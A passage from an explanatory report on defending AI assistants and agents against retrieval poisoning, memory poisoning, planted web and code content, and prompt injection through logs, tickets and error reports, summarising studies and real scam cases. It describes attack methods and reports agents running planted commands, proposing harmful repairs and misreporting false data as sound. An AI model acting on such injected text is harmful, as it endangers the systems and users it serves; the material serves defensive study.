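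The software should label a passage as official only after this check, regardless of any claims in the passage itself. *One Shot Dominance* shows how much a claim of authority can matter. The researchers chose questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without looking anything up, and mixed altered documents with correct ones. When three quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o gave the false answer 2.5% of the time. When the altered documents also claimed institutional backing, the rate rose to 46.1%. The same rule covers false updates like those Lu and colleagues tested, so a notice that the timeout has changed should count only if the manufacturer signed it.

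The document store should keep every earlier version of a document and record who made each change and when. If someone changes a 30 to a 3 in a procedure, a reviewer can then check that line without rereading the whole procedure. The history also lets the unit restore the old text and helps an investigator find the passage behind a bad answer. After restoring a document, the unit has to rebuild the document's embeddings and clear any saved search results, or the assistant may keep using the false version.

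These controls leave some gaps. An attacker might control both the technician's account and the reviewer's, and a script cannot check a value that is missing from the approved table. So the unit still has reason to limit the harm a bad passage can do once it is in the store.

### Filtering what the search returns

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) proposes two filters that work on the search without changing the model. Both look for bait, which is text added to make the search select a document for a question it would not otherwise match.

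RAGPart weakens bait by averaging embeddings. In one setting, it cuts each document into five fragments, converts each fragment into an embedding, and averages the embeddings in every possible group of three, which gives ten versions of the document. It runs the search once for each version and keeps the documents that appear most often. A fragment of a legitimate document usually has a similar meaning to the whole, so averaging changes little. Bait tends to sit in one or two fragments, so averaging those with the others dilutes it.

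RAGMask tries to find the words an attacker added to a document to make the search retrieve it. The software first retrieves more documents than it needs. It then covers a short stretch of each document, measures the document's similarity to the question again, and repeats this along the whole text. If covering a few words makes the similarity drop sharply, those words were probably the main reason the document matched the question. The software removes them and ranks the documents again.

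Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both filters on Natural Questions and on a set of finance questions. They counted an attack as successful if the search returned any poisoned document, whether or not it would have changed an answer. With the search model Multilingual E5, their own strongest attack succeeded on 81% of Natural Questions without a filter, 7% with RAGPart and 4% with RAGMask.

The filters also lost good documents. Without a filter, the same search found at least one useful document for 94% of the questions. RAGPart lowered this to 76% and RAGMask to 80%. The losses were larger with some other search models, so the abstract's claim that the filters preserve usefulness is too strong. RAGMask has a setting for how sharp a drop must be before the software removes the words. On the finance questions, a strict setting cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 7% but also lowered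 the share of questions with a useful document from 74% to 66%. A looser setting lost no useful documents but let the attack succeed 49% of the time.

A false repair ticket is harder to stop because it may contain no bait. The researchers started with irrelevant documents and added text to make the search select them. They acknowledge that the filters may fail against a document that is already relevant to the question, such as one that places Mount Everest in Spain. A ticket that describes the restart fault and recommends 3 seconds is this kind of document, with the useful and harmful words in the same ordinary sentence.

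Filters that look for other signs of an attack could also remove legitimate tickets. Jung and colleagues found that dropping passages that repeat the question did little harm on their benchmarks, because legitimate documents there rarely repeat it. Legitimate tickets might repeat it more often, because a technician's question can closely match the title of an old ticket.

TrustRAG, another defence, removes unusually tight clusters of passages and passages that conflict with what the model learned in training. It was the strongest of the seven defences that Jung and colleagues tried, but it performed very badly on NeoQA, a benchmark about invented events that no model could have learned about. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. On HotpotQA, where models can answer many of the questions without retrieval, it removed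 13% and accuracy fell from 49.1% to 43.7%.

The radio unit's store resembles NeoQA more closely, since it is meant to supply facts that the model lacks. The same problem affects AstuteRAG, which compares retrieved passages with the model's own knowledge and combines the parts that agree. In tests by Chang and colleagues, AstuteRAG cut their attack's average success rate on HotpotQA from 87% to about 41%, but a model could often answer those questions unaided. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *PRA-RAG* that defences of this kind are less effective when the model knows too little to recognise the false text.

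### Answering from each passage separately

If the model reads ten passages together, one persuasive false passage can outweigh nine accurate ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called RobustRAG that prevents this. It divides the retrieved passages into small groups and has the model answer from each group separately, so a poisoned passage can affect only its own group's answer.

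The software still has to combine the answers, which may express the same fact in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It discards the rare keywords and has the model write a final answer from the common ones, without showing it the passages again. Repeating "3 seconds" twenty times in one ticket doesn't help the attacker, because each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count.

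In its simplest form, the method is a vote. Suppose the software retrieves ten passages and the model answers from each one separately. Three are tickets the attacker planted, which recommend 3 seconds instead of the correct 30. For the common restart fault, the other seven are genuine tickets and manual pages that give 30. For an obscure fault code that needs the same setting, only two genuine passages mention the remedy. The other five are about something else, so the model gives no answer from them.

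| | Common restart fault | Obscure fault code |
|---|---|---|
| Honest passages giving 30 | 7 | 2 |
| Poisoned passages giving 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Irrelevant passages giving no answer | 0 | 5 |
| Simple vote | 30 wins, 7 to 3 | 3 wins, 3 to 2 |
| At least four matching answers required | 30 wins | No answer |
| One vote per author, all poison from one login | 30 wins, 7 to 1 | 30 wins, 2 to 1 |

In the simple vote, clean passages win only if they outnumber the poisoned ones. The size of the store and the number of irrelevant passages do not matter. Attackers can choose which question to target, so they have good reason to pick one that few clean passages address.

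Requiring a minimum number of votes helps. If the attacker can place at most three passages, a rule that requires four matching answers prevents those passages from winning on their own. But the assistant would also refuse to answer about the obscure code even when nobody was attacking, because two honest passages are too few. For a setting that could bring down a network, sending the technician to the manual is usually better than giving a confident guess.

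Counting one vote per author makes it harder for an attacker to win by planting several tickets. The last row of the table assumes that each honest passage has a different author. If one specialist wrote both honest passages about the obscure code, the vote would be tied at 1 to 1. An attacker would still win if they had three logins or if their emails became tickets under different names. The software should also not count a closed ticket as independent evidence if the technician only followed the assistant's earlier advice, because wrong advice would then gain votes whenever a technician followed it.

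Generating separate answers also requires running the model several times for each question, which may be too slow on local hardware. The model can miss an answer that depends on two passages, for example if one lists the software version a relay site uses and another gives the timeout for that version. Putting related passages in the same group helps, but then one poisoned passage can corrupt the whole group's answer.

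### What a certified guarantee promises

Xiang and colleagues do more than test RobustRAG against known attacks. For some questions they prove a lower limit on the quality of its answer. If M is a score for the answer, the guarantee has this form:

*M ≥ τ for every possible set of up to k′ planted passages*

For a question with one right answer, M is 1 if the assistant gives it and 0 otherwise. A certificate with τ = 1 means the assistant will answer correctly whatever an adaptive attacker writes in the planted passages and wherever they appear in the search results. This is much stronger than a low attack success rate, which covers only the attacks somebody tried.

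On the RealtimeQA benchmark, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly when nobody attacked it, and for 38% of questions the researchers could prove that its answer would stay correct under attack. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly, with no such proof for any answer. The evaluation concentrated on weak attackers, such as one who controls a single passage out of ten. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG and injected instructions from over 90% to about 10%.

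*RAGSentinel* (2026), which proposes another certified defence, says RobustRAG is proven to always return accurate answers when the number of malicious documents is bounded. In the RobustRAG paper, Xiang and colleagues claim this only for certain questions. They also say that a system relying on the retrieved passages alone cannot be robust unless useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, which is why the obscure fault code is a problem.

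The limit k′ is an assumption about the attacker, and the voting method does not enforce it. When Jung and colleagues planted ten documents per question, poisoned passages made up more than half of those retrieved, and RobustRAG's guarantee no longer applied. The attack then succeeded on 53% to 64% of HotpotQA questions, depending on the model. To rely on a certificate, a unit has to enforce the limit itself through write permissions, review and caps on how many passages one author can contribute.

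Tan and colleagues designed PRA-RAG to avoid running the model many times. The software forms many small combinations of the retrieved passages and converts each one into an embedding. It looks for the smallest region that contains more than half of the combinations, takes the combination at the centre, and gives the model a weighted average of that combination's embeddings. With 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, PRA-RAG answered 71% of MS-MARCO questions correctly, and the attack succeeded on 1%.

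This method requires most combinations of passages to be clean, which is harder to achieve than a majority of clean passages. If the software combines ten passages in pairs, there are 45 pairs. With two poisoned passages, 28 of the pairs are clean, which is more than half. With three, only 21 are clean, so the condition fails even for the common restart fault, where a simple vote would have given the right answer.

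PRA-RAG's certificate limits how far poison can move the combined embedding, but does not directly guarantee that the answer is correct. When the poison names a false mountain or chief executive, a small movement may be a reasonable sign of safety. But tickets that give timeouts of 3 seconds and 30 seconds have almost the same embedding, so poison could change the recommended timeout tenfold while hardly moving the combined embedding. A buyer who hears that a product is "provably robust" should ask what the proof limits, how many poisoned passages it allows, and for what share of realistic questions it holds.

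### Notes the assistant saves for later

Saved memory is a small document store that the assistant writes. After a conversation, the software may keep notes such as a user's preferred format or the result of an earlier repair. Some systems search these notes as they would search tickets. Others add them to every conversation, so the model receives a corrupted note with every question.

Suppose a technician asks the assistant to summarise a false ticket, and the assistant saves the note "Radios at the relay site use a 3-second timeout." The next week, the technician asks about a different fault in a new conversation. The search returns nothing false, but the saved note is in the context, so the assistant recommends 3 seconds. Deleting the ticket no longer helps, because the note remains. The note may not mention the ticket, and because the assistant phrased it, it looks like something the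 assistant had established for itself.

The Brazilian Air Force assistant turns users' comments into standing rules, which are also a kind of saved memory. If it accepted a comment about a technical value as readily as it accepted the request for numbered lists, one mistaken or malicious comment could influence answers until somebody removed the rule.

Earlier conversation can also protect an answer. *One Shot Dominance* tested GPT-3.5 with three rounds of relevant conversation before the target question. The attack's success fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, from 74% to 54% on MS-MARCO and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that this happened because the extra context supported the correct answers. They did not test a conversation that already contained the false answer, which a corrupted note would supply.

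The safest choice is to save nothing, and a repair assistant may lose little by starting each conversation without memory. If the unit wants memory, it can allow notes about format and language but no technical values. The assistant would then look up values such as a timeout each time in the document store, which has review and version history. A script can enforce most of this rule by rejecting notes that contain a setting or a command.

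The assistant should keep each user's saved notes separate, so that a bad note affects only that user. If several people need the same information, it belongs in the document store, where someone can review it. The software should show the user the exact text of a note and ask before saving it. It should record the date, the conversation and any passages the note came from. If the unit later withdraws a ticket, it can use these records to find and delete the notes based on that ticket. An expiry date on each note will remove some of those the unit misses.

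Administrators can test whether memory is affecting an answer by asking the restart question twice, once with saved notes and once without. If the recommended timeout changes, they should read the notes before anyone uses the assistant again. Matching answers are only limited evidence that the notes are clean, because a corrupted note may affect only questions they haven't asked.

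## Controlling what the assistant takes from the web and from code repositories

Review and access limits protect the radio unit's document store, but not answers drawn from other sources. If no manual or ticket covers a fault, an assistant with web access will search the web. The software turns the technician's question into a search query, fetches a few highly ranked pages and adds their text to the model's context. A stranger who gets a page into those results can supply part of the answer without access to the unit's systems.

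Coding assistants collect project files in much the same way. Suppose a programmer in the unit maintains the scripts that configure its radios. While the programmer types, the assistant gathers nearby code, related files and parts of the outside libraries the project uses, and sends them to the model with the request. Other people wrote much of this code, and the programmer seldom knows which parts the assistant has sent.

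False material from the web or a code repository can quickly reach an assistant's answers. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that Reddit posts claimed Donald Trump had died of rabies. For some time, DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated this to people who asked whether the president was dead. Most of them probably did not believe it, but a wrong timeout for a radio would be easier to believe.

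### Working code that leads to bad suggestions

A file can mislead a coding assistant even when every line in it works. In *XOXO* (short for "cross-origin context poisoning"), Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed shared code without altering its function, mostly by renaming variables, and examined what assistants then wrote alongside it. Assistants merge code from many contributors into one prompt without marking who wrote which part.

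The researchers demonstrated the attack on GitHub Copilot. They shortened one variable name in a web application, which did not change how the program ran. Copilot had suggested a safe database search function when the variable had its original name. When a second programmer asked for the function after the change, Copilot put the user's search text straight into the database command, which would let a stranger run their own commands. It made the unsafe suggestion consistently across repeated sessions. GitHub has since fixed this particular case.

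In a broader test, Štorek and colleagues gave eight models programming problems along with three solved problems from the same collection, and searched for name changes that made the model's answer fail. On average, they succeeded on 73.2% of the tasks the model had previously got right. The average was 83.7% in the two tests where any bug counted as a success, and 52.3% in the third, where the code had to do its job and also contain a security flaw.

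These rates measure how often the researchers could find a harmful change, not how often any one change does harm. Finding a change that caused a bug took about 20 to 500 queries on average, depending on the model and the test, and finding one that caused a security flaw took thousands. A real attacker would also need permission to change the shared code, and would have to guess well what the victim will ask for and which files the assistant will collect. The newest models tested were GPT 4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current assistants would resist.

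The result is more worrying, though, because an unguided search did nearly as well as one that used the model's confidence to choose the next change. That guidance raised success by at most about nine percentage points. Models of this generation were apparently so sensitive to names that an honest colleague tidying up a file could have caused the same fault by accident.

The resulting errors are hard to see in review because they are usually omissions, such as a missing check on the user's input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one function that failed only when it received a list with a single item. For nearly half the problems in one benchmark, at least one model wrote faulty code that still passed more than 90% of the tests. Training models on examples of the attack did not help much, and the attack still succeeded more than 87% of the time.

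### Research agents and planted datasets

An agent that gathers its own evidence gives outsiders more opportunity to plant false data, because nobody has chosen its sources in advance. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested one such agent each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, running on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One researcher altered or extended genuine public data on five subjects, such as the safety of self-driving cars, and added a description in support of the false result. Another independently wrote the research requests, none of which mentioned a dataset. The team kept the altered data in private repositories but made it appear in the agents' searches as if it were public.

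In 450 runs, the agents downloaded the planted dataset 84% of the time. They presented the false findings in their final write-up without warning in 49.6% of runs, and with a caveat or some doubt in another 9.8%. They flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs, and mostly attributed it to honest error. One agent described a planted dataset as pre-registered, meaning that its makers had published their plan before collecting the data, although nothing in the description suggested this. Others questioned the genuine dataset because the planted dataset's description criticised it.

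Longer and more critical requests led to fewer false conclusions, but not always because the agents were more careful. The share of runs with a false conclusion fell from 61.3% with the shortest requests to 26.7% with the most critical ones. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute a large part of this drop to agents that never downloaded the planted data, sometimes only because their search terms were too broad or too narrow. But in their figures, downloads fell by only 14 percentage points while false conclusions fell by almost 35, so most of the drop came from agents that had already downloaded the data. Often these agents set it aside because it did not suit the method the request called for.

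Neither explanation involves the agent spotting the manipulation. Agents flagged it in 3.3% of runs with the shortest requests and 6.0% of runs with the most critical ones, a difference that chance could explain. A sound answer to a carefully worded request therefore gives the user little reason to expect the agent to reject false data the next time it finds it.

Explicit checks worked much better than a general instruction. When the team told the agents to behave as rigorous and sceptical scientists, 16.7% of runs still presented the false findings without a warning. The team also had the agents audit each dataset by looking for papers that cite it, signs that other people use it, odd statistics, disagreement with related datasets, and deliberate manipulation. With the audit, no run presented the false findings without a warning, although 8.7% still included them with one. The audit also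 wrongly advised against genuine datasets in three cases.

Comparison with related datasets best predicted whether the audit would label the planted data high-risk, followed by odd statistics. Citations and popularity were less informative, and an attacker can fake popularity because most of the hosting sites count downloads by the dataset's owner. An adaptive attacker would redesign the planted data to pass the audit, which the team did not do, and all five subjects were social questions on which honest studies disagree. Still, the radio unit could copy the comparison check. If an agent finds a table of reply times for the radio online, someone can compare it with the unit's own logs.

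### Documented cases

False customer-service numbers are the best-documented harm from planted web text. *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (The Washington Post, 2025) recounts how Alex Rivlin looked for Royal Caribbean's telephone number before a cruise and called one highlighted in Google's AI Overviews. The person he spoke to knew the company's shuttle prices in Venice, and Rivlin agreed to pay $768. Two false charges appeared the next day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed.

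Scammers post their phone number on review sites and message boards as if it belonged to the company. If enough pages repeat it, a search engine may treat it as fact. The newspaper found the same number listed for other cruise lines in both Google and ChatGPT, and Google said it had acted on several of the examples. This evidence is stronger than most accounts of poisoned AI answers because it includes a named victim, a reporter who found the number independently and a response from Google.

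A second report shows how an attacker benefits when no true answer exists. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* describes a person in India who called a false support number for Swiggy Instamart, a delivery service. The person who answered asked the caller to share their screen and accept a request for money. Swiggy Instamart offers support only by chat, so there was no genuine number to compete with the false one. The account rests on a single Reddit post.

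The practice has since grown into an industry. Three Israeli researchers found active campaigns against 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel sites and banks, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). That figure counts targeted brands and does not show how many customers lost money. Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the official price. Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers fell outside its reward programme for security reports. OpenAI closed their report because it could not reproduce the findings. That is a poor reason to dismiss them, because the same question can get a different answer each time.

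Online shoppers face a similar risk. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about 151 brands. Shops that impersonated a retailer or sold knockoffs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. The problem was worst for smaller brands, and only 9% of the answers that showed such a shop warned the user away from it.

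The evidence for equivalent cases in software is thinner. In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader reported on X that he or she had asked ChatGPT for help with a trading program and that it had recommended a fraudulent web service. The suggested code sent the service the private key to the trader's wallet, and about $2,500 disappeared. The evidence is largely the trader's own account, which does not show whether ChatGPT learned the service's address in training or found it by searching.

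Models also invent names for packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public registries. An attacker can register an invented name and upload malicious code under it, which programmers then install if they follow the model's advice. In an early test, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package under a name that models kept making up, and it received thousands of downloads, which showed that a package doesn't need a reputation to attract users.

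Corrupted documentation could spread such a name further. Some coding tools fetch instructions for software libraries from a shared service, so one false page can mislead every tool that reads it. Security researchers have shown that this attack works, using test pages and no real victims.

### The Pravda network

The main state-linked case is the Pravda network, a large group of Moscow-based websites that publish pro-Kremlin stories but have few human readers. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, argues that the sites exist to influence what chatbots retrieve. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the falsehood in 33% of answers.

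Later studies found much lower rates. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported the false claim and 8% linked to a Pravda site. The paper criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had labelled the claim as disinformation.

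Greene and Shapiro (2026) ran a far larger study, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*. Their software generated questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine. The study covered 6,000 questions, five models and nearly 90,000 answers, according to a summary of the research, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026). Fewer than 10% of answers to questions about a propaganda narrative agreed with it, and the rate was even lower for questions based on ordinary news.

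Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions asked. All 34 links to Pravda sites in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, and none in answers to three broader questions about claims that reputable outlets had already debunked. The wording matters too. Euronews' *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (2025) reports that Russian sources turned up more often when researchers at the think tank ISD asked biased or malicious questions than when they asked neutral ones.

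GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested only data voids, which are subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated disputed claims in about 70% of their answers, counting answers that named the source and warned the reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all their answers on disputed claims. One question was whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, which GDI says had not happened. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact.

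| Audit | Questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Based on 15 false stories from the network | Answers that repeated the falsehood | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13, of which 10 were narrow and 3 broad | Answers that supported the falsehood | 5% |
| ISD, as reported by Euronews | More than 300 about the war, some neutral and some loaded | Answers that contained Russian propaganda | About 20% |
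| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 drawn from propaganda and from news | Answers that agreed with a propaganda narrative | Under 10% |
| GDI | Subjects without mainstream coverage | Answers that repeated a disputed claim, with or without a warning | 70% to 71% |

The table's last column mixes different measures, so the rates cannot be averaged. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) uses another measure, how often answers cite propaganda. It reports that major AI platforms do so most of the time when they answer questions about international conflicts, but an answer can cite a state outlet and still reject its claims.

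*LLMs grooming or data voids?* concludes that gaps in reliable information explain the Pravda links better than manipulation does. The two explanations can overlap because, as the paper acknowledges, people can create such gaps artificially. If someone invents an event, no reputable outlet will have covered it, so a chatbot will find only the invented story. Defenders have to deal with the false page under either explanation.

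All of these audits used questions about news and politics, with no requests for settings, repair procedures or code, so their rates cannot serve as estimates for technical advice. Technical questions are probably open to the same problem, since the web holds little text about any one field radio and a technician's question will often be as narrow as the ones that brought up Pravda sites. However, no one is known to be publishing false radio settings in bulk, and an attacker would need a reason to target this unit's equipment.

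### Deciding what the assistant may use

The unit should begin with a list of approved sources. For the radio, this might contain the manufacturer's documentation site, a standards body and an internal copy of the libraries its scripts use. The program that fetches pages should enforce the list, since a model that is only instructed to prefer good sources may not do so. Each entry should cover part of a site instead of the whole domain, because a manufacturer may host a public forum next to its manuals, and Globes reports that scammers' posts appear on government and university websites.

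A list of banned sites is a weaker control because it doesn't cover new sites. GDI tested a list of 191 sites with Claude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But there was no sign that the ban made the answers more accurate. Ten answers agreed with the disputed claim in one condition and 13 in the other, a difference too small to mean anything.

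For code, the equivalent is to limit which files the assistant may collect. Štorek and colleagues surveyed seven major coding assistants and found that none let users view, limit or log the material the assistant gathered. Where an assistant still lacks these controls, the programmer can open only the folders a task requires. The organisation can also record the assistant's requests on its own network, which is how the researchers learned what the products were sending.

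The next control is to pin versions by naming the exact release of each library and document and refusing any other. The build software checks each library against a recorded hash, and the assistant reads only the documentation for that release. Pinning keeps out unexpected changes but also security fixes, so somebody has to review new releases on a schedule. It does not prevent the attack in *XOXO* if the altered code is in the unit's own project, which colleagues change every day. In that case, the programmer has to rely on testing whatever the assistant suggests.

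Before anyone installs a package that the assistant recommends, a script should check its name against the organisation's approved list. If the name is missing, the script should block the installation until someone has checked who publishes the package, when it first appeared and whether the project it supposedly belongs to mentions it on its official website. Finding the package in a public registry does not show that it is safe, because attackers can register names that assistants invent. Download counts are also weak evidence, as Lanyado's empty package showed. The assistant itself should not have permission to install anything from a public registry.

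Each step of the advice should have its citation and the supporting passage next to it, so that a technician can see that the restart steps came from the manual and the timeout came from a forum. The software should build these citations from its own record of the pages it fetched. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so a reader who checked the links would have missed some of the sources. A link can also make a bad source look respectable. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports that about a third of the answers that linked to Pravda sites but did not support the claim presented the sites as one side of conflicting reports.

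To help a technician judge a citation, the assistant should show the page's date, when the site first appeared, and who runs it. A site that appeared last week deserves suspicion, but an old site may have changed hands, and an old page may describe a previous version of the radio's software. Ownership also matters when several pages agree. The false cruise number seemed reliable because many pages repeated it, and the Pravda network can publish one story on many sites. The software should therefore count pages with the same owner or nearly identical text as one source.

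Finally, the assistant should refuse to recommend a step supported only by a single unknown source, such as a stranger's forum post. One page from the manufacturer is enough, because the unit already knows and trusts that source. The rule should cover anything a person might act on directly, including settings, commands, package names, web addresses and telephone numbers. The software can enforce the rule by checking each of these items against the list of pages it fetched, without relying on the model's stated confidence.

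Suppose a technician asks about a rare fault code, and the search finds only one post, six days old, that recommends a 3-second timeout. The assistant should reply that it has no approved source for the setting, give the manufacturer's contact details from the approved list, and leave out the recommended timeout. It could offer a link to the post, clearly marked as unverified, for a technician who has a test bench and time to use it. Under this rule, the assistant will sometimes withhold a correct fix. The unit may accept that for a setting that can take down the network and relax the rule for advice on changes that are easy to reverse.

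## Separating evidence from instructions in logs, tickets and alerts

The radio unit can refuse advice from an unknown web page, but it needs its own logs. When the radios at the relay site drop each other after a restart, the log is the main record of what happened. Outsiders write part of that record, because software usually logs a failed action with the input that caused it. If somebody tries to log in with a nonexistent user name, the log may contain the name exactly as typed. A web server logs the address of a page it could not find, and a radio may log the name given by an unknown device trying to join the network.

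Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that in security work, the injected text can arrive with the attack itself. A request that probes a server for weaknesses can also contain a message for the assistant that will later read the log. The attacker needs no password, since rejected requests leave a record too. Tickets and alerts have the same problem when they quote a log line or when outsiders can create them.

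### False facts and hidden instructions

Suppose an attacker can get one of three texts into the radio log:

- an order to the assistant to send the network's configuration to an outside address
- a false measurement, such as an average reply time of 1 second when replies really take 20
- a claim that a long timeout caused the fault and that 3 seconds will cure it

The first is an indirect prompt injection, and the second is a false fact. The third falls between them. It supplies a diagnosis and a repair, as the technician requested, but does not address the assistant or mention its instructions. Genuine error messages and closed tickets also contain explanations and fixes, so a filter has little to distinguish it by.

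### Misleading an agent into a harmful repair

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested the third kind of text on agents for IT operations in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026). After an alert, such an agent collects telemetry, looks for the cause, and recommends a repair or carries it out. The simulated attacker had no account, knew nothing about the agent, and could only send requests to the application's public side. The researchers sent requests likely to cause errors, so that the telemetry would record text they had chosen. This text gave a believable cause for the errors and suggested a repair that would make the system easier to attack. The burst of errors also set off the alert that started the agent.

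The researchers tested the attack on test versions of a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service. They used two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs: installing software from the attacker's source, returning to a version with known weaknesses, and loosening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of the 180 trials. The rate was 97% on the social network and 82% on the hotel service, where the attacker could insert text only into logged web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses often garbled it. The rate was 96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1.

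The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had never supplied, and added it to the explanation. An engineer who checked the version would find it correct and might trust the rest.

Ordinary injections did much worse than tailored ones. Pasquini and colleagues took the setup that was easiest to attack and replaced their tailored text with ten familiar injections, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. None worked, and the agent identified the text as malicious in more than half of the trials. But detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed all the tailored texts, and a third detector caught only 15% of them.

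The 90% figure comes from tests that favoured the attacker, because the applications had no faults of their own and the agent was looking for the cause of errors that the attacker had produced. On a network with a real fault, evidence of that fault would compete with the false explanation. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. But an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

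### Hiding an attack from a security assistant

Pandey and Bhujang studied an assistant that reads security logs and cannot run commands. It labels each event as harmless or malicious, writes a summary, or recommends a response. They tested every combination of these three tasks, four kinds of injected text and four levels of defence, including none, for a total of 48 conditions. Each condition used 200 artificial logs, 120 of which recorded attacks. They tested only GPT-4o mini, a small older model.

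In the table below, the first figure in each pair is the attack success rate without a defence. The second is the rate with the defence that did best on average, which was to tell the model that log fields were untrusted and limit it to a few fixed answers.

| Text added to the malicious log | Labels | Summaries | Recommended responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0%, 0% | 7%, 0% | 9%, 1% |
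| False claim to be a security administrator | 68%, 33% | 49%, 24% | 34%, 20% |
| Imitation of the end of the log, followed by a verdict | 17%, 16% | 96%, 38% | 39%, 10% |
| Order made to look like encoded data | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Plain orders never changed a label, although a simulator that the researchers had based on earlier studies predicted that they would succeed 92% of the time without a defence. A test built around such orders would therefore now be a poor measure of an assistant's safety. False claims of authority hid 68% of the malicious logs from the undefended assistant. The fourth text failed completely, which suggests that the model did not miss these attacks on its own.

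Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. The 96% figure includes summaries that left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. None explicitly labelled the event harmless, so a program searching for that label would have missed them all. People also find this kind of omission the hardest to notice in AI answers.

Averaged over all tasks and texts, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% to 11.8% with the strongest defence. This average makes the defended assistant look safer than it is, because half of the texts hardly worked even without a defence. An attacker would use the two that did work, and their average success rate fell from about 51% to 24%. Marking the fields as untrusted cut the success rate of false authority in labelling from 68% to 15%, but adding the limit on answers unexpectedly raised it to 33%.

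### Commands planted in cloud logs

The risk is greater when an assistant can run commands. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) asked eight models to debug a cloud system and planted commands in 32 logs and reports. Most of the commands were disguised as routine repair notes. Ten other items contained realistic errors but no attack. Each model read every item five times, and the test software intercepted the model's commands before they could run.

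| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command with no attack present | Issued the planted command when told not to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 0% |
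| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The planted text seems to have affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the first column alone would make the model look immune. It never copied a planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the trials with an attack and in none without one. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often without an attack as with one, which points to a general readiness to make changes. Some of the harmless items described completed repairs, to test whether a model would repeat them. A radio assistant that repeated every fix it found in an old ticket would cause trouble even without an attacker.

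Recognising an attack did not always prevent harm. In one case, Gemini identified a web address as suspicious and removed it, but still issued the rest of the planted command. GPT-4o rejected a blatant order in all five trials but followed a disguised one in all five, apparently because the disguised text cited an invented procedure number. Microsoft's commercial filter flagged one of the 32 attacks and Google's flagged none, although both flagged the same texts when Shah removed the surrounding log.

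The three studies used different models and measured success differently, so their rates can't be compared directly. All three found that models now resist crude orders fairly well but are much weaker against text that resembles normal operational work.

### Cases in coding assistants

Coding assistants have the same weakness outside the laboratory. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, describes an attack that Tenet Security demonstrated through Sentry, a service that collects software error reports. Sentry's documentation allows developers to publish a key in their web pages, and anyone can use that key to submit an error. Tenet submitted false errors formatted to look like Sentry's own repair guidance. When a developer asked an assistant to fix the open errors, it read the false guidance and ran the commands in it with the developer's permissions.

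Tenet confirmed the weakness in tests on more than 100 real targets and reported an 85% success rate across popular assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The assistants ran the commands even when prompted to ignore untrusted data. Tenet sells protection for such agents, and the article reports no criminal use.

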